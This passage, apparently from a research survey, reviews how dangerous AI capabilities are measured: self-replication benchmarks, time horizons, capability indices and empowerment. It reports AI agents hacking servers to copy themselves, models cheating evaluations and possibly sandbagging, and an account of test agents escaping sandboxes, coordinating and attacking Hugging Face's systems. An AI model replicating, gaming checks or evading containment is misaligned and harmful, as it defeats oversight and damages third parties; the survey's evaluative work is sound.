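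### Replication in graded levels

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) defines a scale for replication that runs from level 0, copying a file within a folder, to level 5, managing copies across many systems. A second scale covers persistence, from a copy that ends with its parent process to one embedded in a machine's hardware.

The benchmark has five tasks. Eight models attempted each task, and 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task were successful. The highest level any model reached on either scale was 2. None of the tasks goes above level 2, so the result does not set an upper limit on what the models can do.

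Each model also receives an "R-score" (unrelated to the reproduction number), which combines success with speed, quietness and economical use of resources. The score is a geometric mean across the tasks, so a very low score on one task pulls down the whole result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks and tied for first place, at 52.76, with a model that passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last, at 7.58, because it was slow and went over budget on two of them.

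Raizada and colleagues defend this as a measure of efficiency. It is a poor measure of danger, because a slow, wasteful agent that completes every step may spread, while an agent that fails a necessary step has an R of 0 however fast it works. Their ranking would be reasonable if speed determined R, but they did not test that. They also left out obtaining money and computing power, which they described as central to the higher levels but too complex to simulate. The agents copied their own program but not the weights of a large model, which need far more than the test machines' disk space of about a gigabyte.

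### Agents that took the computing power

In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported the most complete test so far. The researchers told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto the server, and start the copy. They gave the agent the server's address but no instructions on how to get in. A run counted as a success if the new copy responded to requests.

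The table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model | Release | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

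Excluding refusals is right for measuring capability, but it overstates how often the models complete the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and completed the task in 15% of all runs. The refusals were inconsistent, however, and the researchers could get around them in some models by describing the task differently.

The closed models in the table cannot access their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore showed that it could install a large model on a server it had broken into. Self-replication requires this skill, but Claude would also have to steal its own weights, which the test did not cover. The open models copied themselves in full. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%.

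The records of each stage show that the progress came after the models gained control of the server. Claude Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 of its runs but transferred the weights in only eight and got the copy to respond in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 and usually completed the whole task, more than ten times as often as Opus 4. A test of breaking in alone would have given the two models almost the same score.

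Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies, which the earlier experiments had not done. After the first step, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 9% at the second server and 6% at the third, again without refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, starting from a single prompt and without human intervention. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

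We cannot calculate a realistic R from these success rates. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At the third step's 6% success rate, a copy that made one attempt an hour for 10 days would leave about 14 successors. This estimate is unrealistic because it assumes that every copy can find 240 weakly defended servers with the right equipment.

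Each target in the experiment had one simple flaw, no defences, and expensive processors that few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable targets is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world, but they did not test this. The most important number in R may therefore be how many vulnerable machines there are on the internet.

### The clauses that the tests covered

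None of the four experiments tested the whole definition.

| Part of Wijk's definition | Pan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Raizada and colleagues | Air and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning its upkeep | No | No | No | No |
| Obtaining computing power | Login supplied | Cluster supplied | Machine supplied | Took over a weak server at a known address |
| Installing itself | Yes | Open models only | Agent program only | Open models only |
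| Adapting | Missing software, harsher conditions | Changing load or shrinking service | Little | Chose its own methods against several flaws |
| Copies that can repeat the process | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, over three steps |
| Resisting opposition | Some shutdown scenarios | Automated shutdowns, no human defenders | Simple persistence only | No defenders |

Palisade's result shows that it would be unsafe to base an inability argument on the empty first row, by reasoning that a model that cannot earn money cannot sustain its copies. An agent that takes over other people's servers has no computing bill to pay, so it does not need to earn money. Wijk had anticipated this route and included a related task among his borderline ones, but his definition still requires an agent to fund its copies. Read literally, it would exclude a population of copies that ran entirely on stolen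 computing power, even if R were well above 1. Wijk would presumably have accepted such a population as ARA, since he counted cybercrime as a way to make money. The definition would then need a small change, and Palisade's experiment showed that this change matters.

The experiments also provide evidence on whether scores for the parts predict performance on the whole task. Air and colleagues describe RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark that divides replication into obtaining resources, extracting model weights, installing copies and keeping them running, and tests each separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. Claude Opus 4, a later model, completed Palisade's whole task in only 6% of runs. In this comparison, the scores on the parts seem to overstate the ability to replicate, the opposite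 of what Pan and colleagues reported.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. An agent needs a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt to have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and Opus 4's result was close to that. The tasks and models also differed, so neither comparison establishes how well scores on the separate steps predict replication. A fair test would run the same agent on the separate steps and on the whole chain, with the same number of attempts. Palisade's stage records come closest, but they cover the steps only in sequence.

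In June 2026, a month after Palisade's results, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) still described agents as not yet capable of fully autonomous replication with publicly available techniques, citing 2025 work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. This is compatible with Palisade's results if "fully" includes finding targets, surviving opposition and meeting the costs, none of which Palisade tested.

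The evidence on models' propensity to self-replicate is more reassuring, but the results depend heavily on the circumstances. According to Air and colleagues, the UK institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. In a 2024 experiment, however, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that set-up, the rate was 0.5%. A person can also tell a model to replicate, as happened with Palisade's agents, and a criminal could do the same.

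### How much replication matters

METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to Air and colleagues, it treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Around the same time, developers began to give replication less weight. Anthropic had listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but reclassified it as a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer determines whether a model can be released.

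One argument for giving self-replication less weight is that rogue copies would be poor competitors. In later forum comments, Wijk wrote that shutting down every rogue AI operation might be quite tough, but that people could certainly limit their scale. He would be surprised if rogue agents could compete with legitimate organisations that have many more processors. To stay relevant, the copies would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories' models despite having far less computing power. In terms of R, the copies might spread for a time and then run out of machines to rent or steal. The remaining population would be hard to eradicate but too small to threaten anyone's control of the world.

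Wijk's argument depends on legitimate developers facing no slowdown, regulatory obstacle or alignment problem. If governments or companies paused the development of more capable models, rogue copies would not be bound by the pause and could catch up. A small surviving population would then matter most when people were being most careful. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post, goes further, describing replication in the wild as a possible point of no return. Its author wants a non-proliferation treaty before that point and considers openly released models a severe threat. Palisade's results strengthen the concern about open models, since those were the models that copied themselves in full, but they do not show that the process would be irreversible.

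The threshold would also be useful even if rogue copies always lost, because many direct dangers seem to require at least the skills that ARA requires, such as keeping itself running, recovering from mistakes and finding resources. Examples of these dangers include an AI that carries out a long criminal campaign alone or improves itself without supervision. Ruling out ARA would therefore rule out many of them, and replication is more concrete and easier to test than most. Once a model is capable of ARA, evaluators have to examine each danger separately, which is hard when there are so many routes to something like self-improvement.

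This is a good reason to test for ARA, but it doesn't protect against harms that involve human help. A person can provide the money, servers and judgement that the model lacks, so a model might be unable to survive alone and still help somebody design a weapon. The defence also holds only if ARA skills are necessary for the other dangers, not merely correlated with them.

METR still uses rogue replication as a standard of this kind. It evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two threats, rogue replication and the automation of AI research, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor for both. Part of the evidence was the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR estimated the time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

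*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimates that autonomous replication would require a time horizon of weeks. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, roughly 30 times METR's figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or five doublings. At the doubling time of about four months cited by Air and colleagues, a model would reach that horizon some 20 months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Palisade's agents copied a model across a chain of weak servers well before then, so the estimate can apply only to the harder parts of the definition, which require an agent to support itself and survive opposition.

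## Measures that need no list of components

A time horizon rates a whole system with one number and needs no theory about which skills make the system dangerous. If a number like this could flag a dangerous system, evaluators would not have to know the components of a runaway AI before testing for one. They would need only a good reason to believe that no system below a certain level could cause the harm. With H for the hazard, Q for the measured quantity and q for a threshold, the claim is

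H → Q ≥ q

This is the same as the earlier condition for relying on a list, except that the list here has only one item. A reading above the threshold is only a reason to investigate.

### Reading a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, describes more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate.

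The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time, which is equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

Two points are enough to determine the whole curve. In August 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed on LessWrong. For the formula to give 80% at 25 minutes, (25/137)ᵇ must equal 0.25, so b is about 0.81. The curve then predicts the success rate at any other task length.

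| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The first and last rows extrapolate the curve beyond the tasks that METR can test well, but they show why the chosen success rate matters. A company that wants software to run its payroll needs something like the 99% horizon, which for GPT-5 was half a minute, but a thief who can try again after each failure may accept a 9% success rate.

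Repeated attempts help the thief only if failures are partly due to luck. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

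### The ceiling

METR's estimates rose until they reached the limit of its tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, but Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the upper limit of that model's ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones.

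In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported tasks of "roughly 16 hours", omitting that the figure was a lower bound. A developer with a limit of 20 hours could treat "roughly 16" as a pass, even though the model may have crossed the limit.

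The next month, METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave values of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours. If a developer set a limit of 40 hours, the model would be within it on the first value but over it on the other two.

Cheating also makes long tasks hard to score. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes runs on long tasks that appeared successful but in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. METR reviewers check suspicious runs by hand and decide how to score them. Because the set has few long tasks, each decision can have a large effect on the estimate.

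METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where a task called for judgement. In one task, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

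Tests with longer tasks can measure more capable systems, but they still have a top score. METR has also tried a measure that has none. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, in which people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A contest like this still leaves room for improvement after models saturate a pass-or-fail test, but the figures describe one narrow kind of work.

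### How much depends on the tasks

Measuring a time horizon does not require a list of dangerous skills, but it does require a list of tasks, and the result depends on which tasks are chosen. METR (2026) revised its task pool in January and re-estimated the time horizons of the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours.

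The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis under different assumptions about them. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Forecasters can still use the trend, but this uncertainty makes it harder to tell whether a system has crossed a red line set at a particular time horizon.

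Multiplying task time by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a developer set a limit of 30 minutes and its model had a horizon of 3, the model would be much closer to the limit than the tenfold gap suggests.

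Some critics think the whole scale is misleading. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic, citing limitations that METR itself had listed. A computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and very few punish mistakes. An AI trying to keep running on stolen servers would face opponents who respond to what it does, and one careless step could expose it. In its own risk assessment, METR found agents weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an adversary than at software projects whose results are easy to check. A long horizon on METR's tasks may therefore overstate a system's ability to evade people who are looking for it.

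Horizons also appear to overstate performance in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, agents handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than the horizons Naam projected from the models' general benchmark scores. Part of the gap arises because METR's contractors are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may finish a task up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold allowance for this would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Overstated horizons make a safety limit more cautious, but nobody can treat a horizon measured on benchmarks as the length of a real attack that a system could carry out.

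### Capability indices and training compute

A broader set of tests should depend less on any one kind of task. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale and accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to Naam, an increase of about five ECI points has coincided with a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon.

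Such an index is better suited to deciding which systems need closer testing than to deciding which are dangerous. It takes little extra work, because most of the benchmark results already exist, and a developer could agree in advance to run expensive tests whenever a new model gained a certain number of points. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly use general capability to decide which developers independent auditors should examine. They want audits for developers of "frontier" systems, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

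A relative definition stays current without anyone having to revise a number, but it drops systems that fall more than a year behind, even though they remain just as capable of causing harm. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, after better models had pushed it out of the definition.

The more common criticism is that a general score can hide a strength in one domain. Von Wendt's imagined AI, which is superhuman at strategy and persuasion but cannot recognise a picture, might score poorly on a broad index. Real models are less uneven, but their ranking changes with the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

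A small difference on the index may reveal little about a danger such as hacking, as a test by the UK AI Security Institute shows. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol has an ECI of 162, only four points below GPT-6 Astra. By Naam's rule of thumb, four points correspond to a time horizon about 1.7 times as long, which would not lead anyone to expect a change from complete failure to near-complete success.

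The difficulty of this test may have fallen between the two models' abilities, in which case GPT-6 Astra need not have any particular strength in hacking. Either way, someone who looked only at the index would have missed a change that mattered a great deal to the owners of company networks.

A model can also improve in one domain without improving in another. According to thezvi's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's assessment found that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached a new threshold for AI self-improvement, while its scores on some biological tests had slipped slightly. The commentary raises the possibility that the model recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose, so the lower scores may not reflect a real loss of ability.

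Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a cruder measure but has the advantage that developers know it before the model exists. A common approximation for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and the tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵, so this one would fall just below the line. A developer whose model is above the line can dispute the presumption, but otherwise has to evaluate the model and reduce its most serious risks.

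The law therefore uses compute only to trigger closer testing. Compute is a less reliable trigger when capability rises faster than computing power. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that the company's internal version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI assistance. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If METR is right, models under a fixed compute limit would become more capable each year. A specialised model can also stay far below the limit, because it doesn't need training on other subjects.

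### Empowerment

Compute and benchmark scores are both indirect signs of what a system could do to the world. Some researchers have tried to measure influence itself. An agent has influence if its choice of action makes a difference to what happens later, whatever it happens to want. Information theory has a quantity for this, called mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines an agent's empowerment in a state s as the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of K actions and the state s′ in which the agent ends up:

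E(s) = max I(a₁, …, a_K ; s′ | s)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in K steps, in bits.

Suppose a robot stands on a five-by-five grid. At each step, it can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay where it is.

| Position | States after one step | Empowerment | States after two steps | Empowerment |
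|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.3 bits | 13 | 3.7 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.6 bits | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Locked in one square | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

If the robot's controls broke and it moved at random regardless of its commands, it would visit many squares but have zero empowerment, because its commands would not affect where it went. Unlocking a door would raise a working robot's empowerment before it had gone anywhere. A password or a payment account could do the same for an AI agent, which is why the measure appeals to people who want to detect dangerous situations without listing them.

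The definition uses the largest mutual information, which can be much higher than the value for random choices. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chooses at random, it almost never uses the exceptional action, and the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. The maximum is one bit, because the agent can choose between two outcomes. If the exceptional action were copying itself to another server, a measure based on random choices would barely register it.

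### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Empowerment describes what an agent can influence, but not whether it will try to gain more influence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) connected the two mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They defined the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals, if it acted optimally for each one. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping a range of options open is optimal for most goals.

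For example, an agent might either let itself be switched off or stay on and choose among three other final states. It cares only about the final state, and its goal ranks all four in a random order. Being switched off comes first in a quarter of the rankings, so staying on is the best policy for the other three-quarters. With 99 other final states, staying on would be best for 99% of rankings. The symmetry is that the agent's options if it stays on include a copy of the shutdown option, along with others.

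The proof covers agents that act optimally in a finite world that they can observe completely. "Most" refers to the different ways of assigning the same rewards to different outcomes, but developers do not assign rewards at random. A company could train a system to prefer being switched off when asked, and the theorem does not give the probability that this training would work. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to many agents that do not act optimally, as long as changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. Neither result predicts what a particular language model will do, but both give a reason to watch for gains in power, since power helps with many different goals.

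### Estimating empowerment for language-model agents

Calculating empowerment exactly requires a list of possible states, which nobody has for the internet. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates it from records of agents at work. The method, EELMA, converts the text of each observation and action into numbers that represent its meaning, so that two descriptions of the same place count as the same. A neural network is trained to identify which later observation followed from a given moment, once with the agent's action as input and once without it. The more the action improves the network's predictions, the more influence the action had on what followed.

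EELMA measures what the researchers call effective empowerment, which is the influence of the actions an agent actually chooses, whereas empowerment as defined above is the maximum over all the actions it could choose. An agent that chose actions with little influence throughout a test would get a low score even if it were capable of much more, so the method has the same elicitation problem as any other capability test.

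On grid puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the researchers could calculate the true values, and EELMA's estimates followed them closely. They then tested agents in a more realistic setting, using four kinds of simulated website. On three, agents with more effective empowerment also did better at their assigned tasks, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no such relation, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. The correlation across all the websites together was only 0.39.

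In the experiment most relevant to safety, an agent based on GPT-4o had to find a hidden password for a shop's administration pages and log in. It succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. EELMA was given no information about passwords, but its estimates averaged 0.27 bits for valid login entries and slightly less than zero for invalid ones. (True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative figure comes from the approximation.) This is modest evidence that a general measure can detect a gain in access that nobody had listed.

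In the same study's customer-service test, where all the models did badly, smaller models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages, which raised their empowerment scores. On a simulated copy of Reddit, 40% of the runs by Alibaba's Qwen model left the sandbox and visited outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as a distortion because the agent failed its task while its empowerment rose. A safety tester would want to know that an agent had left its sandbox, but could not tell from the score alone whether it had escaped or was just triggering error messages.

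EELMA is also far from covering the situations people fear most. It adds only about 5% to the computing needed to run the agents on the simulated websites, but each new environment needs its own collection of runs. Song and colleagues call scaling to more complex environments an open challenge. Their measure also leaves out indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide, so it could miss an AI that persuaded an employee to act for it.

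### Choosing the threshold

A low reading can support an argument that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, as it did in METR's 2024 protocol. But current models are well past the one-hour level that METR considered reassuring at the time.

Above the threshold, a developer can tell little from the score about what to do. An ECI of 166 does not show whether to restrict access to biological advice, strengthen the company's network or watch for manipulation of staff. It also does not show how the system will behave. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish or appear to finish, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power. A time horizon would not distinguish between these two kinds of behavior.

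A developer who uses a general measure still has to justify its threshold. To defend a limit of 40 hours rather than 400, the developer has to explain which harm becomes possible at 40 and why it could not happen sooner. This requires defining the danger, even though the measure doesn't require a list of its components.

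## Finding hazards that no list contains

A developer can justify a threshold only for a harm that somebody has described, so evaluators also need ways to find harms not yet described. They can explore a model's behaviour without a fixed plan, have AI models write or run the tests, or study cases where a system behaved unexpectedly.

### Searching without a named target

In open-ended red teaming, testers look for failures without a list of what to expect. They may start with a new tool or an odd reply and investigate it, whereas the red team behind an inability argument works backwards from a particular harm.

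People run out of time and ideas, so developers also use AI models to write tests. A researcher describes a trait, a model writes hundreds of questions about it, and a second model discards the poor ones. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic produced 154 sets of questions in 2022, many of them this way, and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back. The researchers still chose the traits, so the method mostly searched more thoroughly within topics people had already thought of.

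An auditing agent is an AI system that tries to provoke failures in another and adapts to its replies. OpenAI now combines such agents with fixed tests and monitoring of real use, according to *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a December 2026 report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина. The company accepts that fixed tests cover only known risks in selected environments. It also warns that an auditor's findings depend on its access and resources, and do not show how often a failure occurs in practice. For example, users may never encounter a failure that an auditor needs 500 attempts to provoke.

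These methods work without a list of causes, but a person or an AI model acting as judge still has to look at the record of a test and recognise that something in it is harmful. Incident studies also require this judgement, although the damage usually makes the harm easier to recognise.

### What developers promise to look for

Few AI companies commit to this kind of search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It scored each document against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies scored near zero on the criteria for identifying unknown risks through open-ended red teaming. Their frameworks concentrated on categories fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons,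 and described no process for detecting new threats.

The companies also did badly on most other subjects. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk identification as a whole, which includes known risks, was 16%. Even a company that copied the best existing practice on every risk identification criterion would have scored only 47%.

These scores measure written promises. A company may search for unknown dangers without promising to, and Stelling and colleagues note that they judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The promises still matter because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and skipping an open-ended search violates the framework only if the framework promised one.

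### Harm built from ordinary steps

Some hazards are hard to list because they come from combining actions that each look acceptable. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 tests of such combinations for agents that operate a computer. They first defined ten categories of harm, such as data theft and destructive actions, and ten ways of disguising a harmful aim, such as splitting it into innocent-looking subtasks.

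The researchers then hid the aim inside a routine job. The agent receives some files, a document with gaps to fill, and a check that its work must pass, but only a harmful answer passes. For example, an agent might have to repair a backup program whose test succeeds only if a copy of the data also goes to an outside address. The researchers started with more than 8,000 candidate tasks and removed those that did not run. They used two AI models to check that the rest were harmful in the intended way, and had people remove near-duplicates and unrealistic cases.

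Another AI model then read the full record of each run and decided whether the agent had done the harm. The highest rate of harm was 82.9%, for the Chinese model GLM-4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software for programmers. The table compares four of the models in Claude Code and in OpenClaw, an open-source alternative.

| Model | Harmful runs in OpenClaw | Harmful runs in Claude Code |
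|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 71.1% | 24.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.0% | 78.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 70.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.1% | 20.4% |

Kimi-K2 looks much safer than its successor in Claude Code but more dangerous than its successor in OpenClaw. Of the six models Feng and colleagues tested in both, three did worse in Claude Code and three did worse in OpenClaw. These results do not support their claim that rates were consistently higher in OpenClaw. They better support the broader conclusion that a model's safety in one piece of agent software is a poor guide to its safety in another.

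The rates call for some caution because the researchers filtered the candidate tests by running them with one model, Qwen3-Coder, so the remaining tests are ones that such an agent can carry out. The overall rates also do not separate the effect of spreading a harm over many steps from a general tendency to do harmful work. AgentHazard tests combinations, but it draws them from a hundred pairings of harm and disguise that its builders chose in advance. Each test follows a single agent, so the benchmark does not cover harm that arises between agents.

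### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards it applies to its products and relied on isolated environments, called sandboxes, to contain them. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model did most of the damage.

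The isolation had begun to fail two months earlier. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents in training had started leaving each other notes in a shared service for installing software. On 12 May one wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that it could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the notes, and testing resumed on 7 July.

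The next day an agent started a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used it over the following days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. They ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July.

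The share of agents that took part depends on which agents one counts.

| Group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched in the tests | Tens of thousands | Under 4% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

The first figure assumes at least 20,000 agents. The agents that found the board were not typical, so the last figure does not mean that nine in ten of all the agents would have joined if they had seen it. Most of those that found it had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to reach the board when they had more computing effort available. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times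 as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents divided the work among themselves. During its active periods, a single agent issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of success but gave the group information. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, although METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted. Some agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not damage real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

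### The apparent motive

OpenAI and METR describe the motive differently. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks online. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. By then, the agents could produce the correct flags. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer.

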